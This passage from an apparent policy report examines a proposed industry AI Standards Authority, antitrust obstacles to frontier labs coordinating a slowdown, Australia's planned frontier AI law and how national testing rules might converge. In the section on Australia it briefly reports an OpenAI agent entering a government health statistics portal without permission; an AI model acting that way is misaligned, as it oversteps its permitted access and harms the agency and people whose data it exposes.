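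Putting respected outsiders in charge might ease that fear. The working group had discussed former officials from both parties, including Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, but had not approached everyone on its list.

The Information reported in September that the companies hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. One news aggregator has since reported that the Authority has launched, but the companies have not publicly confirmed this.

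### How far competitors may cooperate

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, such as those that fix prices, and judge most others by weighing their effects on competition, a method called the rule of reason. Companies probably face little legal risk if they share a method for testing models, but agreeing to delay their models means agreeing to supply less, which is much closer to what the law was written to prevent.

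Dario Amodei wrote in his September essay that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A few days later Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), objected to such requests without naming Anthropic. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He thinks they want barriers that protect them from challengers. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that he also warned of "moat digging".

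The companies gave different replies. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said the three laboratories had been working together on safety for several weeks and needed no waiver to talk about it. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. These positions are compatible if OpenAI meant only that the laboratories could talk without a waiver, and the later request was for permission to delay jointly.

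In November, the Chamber of Commerce, an American business lobby, consulted antitrust experts, most of whom opposed an exemption. *AI & Antitrust* (2026) shows that many of them still wanted guidance from the agencies. The Justice Department can state in a business review letter whether it would challenge a planned agreement, and the FTC can give an advisory opinion. The Chamber published the experts' answers without names or a count, so they don't reliably show what the profession thinks, but they explain the legal difficulty well.

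One expert warned against letting agencies weigh harm to competition against gains in safety. In a 1978 case, the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected that defence. Frontier developers who agreed on a pause would risk the same ruling if they admitted that it reduced competition but argued that it made the public safer.

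Another expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for standards that shut out rivals. In the early 1980s, for example, makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring recruited people to join a fire-safety association and vote against plastic conduit. The Supreme Court later allowed a plastic conduit manufacturer's lawsuit against them to stand. Open-model developers could bring a similar complaint if the Authority wrote tests that only closed models could pass.

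The lack of a supervisor makes the antitrust problem worse. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that fixed commissions on the New York Stock Exchange were immune from antitrust law because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise them. An AI body with FINRA's structure but no supervisor could not rely on that reasoning. A 2004 statute gives standards organisations some protection, including lower damages, but only if they have open procedures and a balance of interests. A body whose three founders left out most of their competitors might not qualify.

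The Authority's planned work on testing, incident reports and auditors probably fits within existing law if its procedures are open. A joint slowdown carries much more legal risk. If a statute required the slowdown, each developer would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement with its rivals. Companies that sincerely want to slow down therefore have a reason to ask for legislation.

### When one country changes the fallback for all

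Australia announced on 10 November 2026 that it would pass such a law, with binding rules for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country, though the law would not require a pause. In June, an OpenAI agent had entered a government health statistics portal without permission, which the prime minister disclosed in September. The government released the recommendations of a review of the incident on the same day it announced the law.

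Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists six proposed duties. Companies would have to secure their models during development and deployment, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks, and adapt as the standards change. A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would advise the regulator.

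The plan leaves the most contested details open. The government has not said which companies count as frontier developers, what independent evaluation involves, what "rapidly" means, how large the penalties will be or when the law will start. It also has not decided whether information a company volunteers about an incident could later be used to punish that company. A parliamentary committee recommended limits on such use. Without such limits, the threat of penalties could discourage companies from making the reports the regulator needs.

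Australia's market is fairly small, so its threat is weaker than Europe's unless the two sets of rules overlap. Suppose a testing programme costs a developer 10 a year, each market's paperwork costs another 1, and the developer earns 3 a year in Australia. It would not build the programme for Australia alone. But if it already runs the same tests for Europe, staying in Australia costs only 1 more, so it gains 2 a year by staying. An early law in a large market can therefore make later laws in smaller markets credible.

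Illinois's audit law could change the legal fallback from within the United States. A developer cannot easily keep separate internal safety procedures for one state, so an Illinois audit may cover much of what the company does elsewhere. If the state accepted auditors certified by the planned Standards Authority, companies would also have a reason to care about the Authority's approval. But President Trump has tried to stop individual states from regulating AI, and if he succeeded, companies might no longer have to take a state's law into account.

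Critics fear that separate national laws will entrench the differences between countries, because each government hires its own inspectors, trains companies in its own forms and defends its own definitions, and later finds these hard to give up. Others argue that separate laws create demand for a joint standard, because companies grow tired of passing different tests of the same model. If each national test costs a developer 4 a year and a common test accepted by every country would cost 10, the common test is cheaper once three countries require their own.

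| Countries with their own test | Cost of separate tests | Saving from a common test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −6 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 |
| 6 | 24 | 14 |

A developer facing one national law has no reason to want the common test, but one facing six would save 14 a year by using it. This supports the optimists' view of companies, but not of governments, which also have to accept the common test and do not receive the saving. A very large developer might not press governments hard to accept it, since six separate tests burden its smaller rivals more.

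A statute can make convergence easier by setting a general duty and letting the regulator recognise outside standards. The regulator can then adopt a common test later without new legislation, whereas changing a test written into the statute requires another vote. Someone still has to write the common standard on time, and the committee behind the European standards for the AI Act missed its deadline.

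So far, governments seem to be converging on the kinds of duty they impose. The Australian list has much in common with the safety chapter of the European code, including outside evaluation, incident reports and written safety frameworks. Chatham House had argued that the Brussels effect had yet to appear in AI. The Australian plan is some evidence that European ideas are spreading, although the breach of the health portal gave Australia its own reason to act. Convergence will be harder to sustain when Australia defines independent evaluation. If its regulator accepts evaluations that developers have already commissioned under the European code, the two laws will work almost as one standard, but if it requires a different kind, developers will have to meet both requirements.
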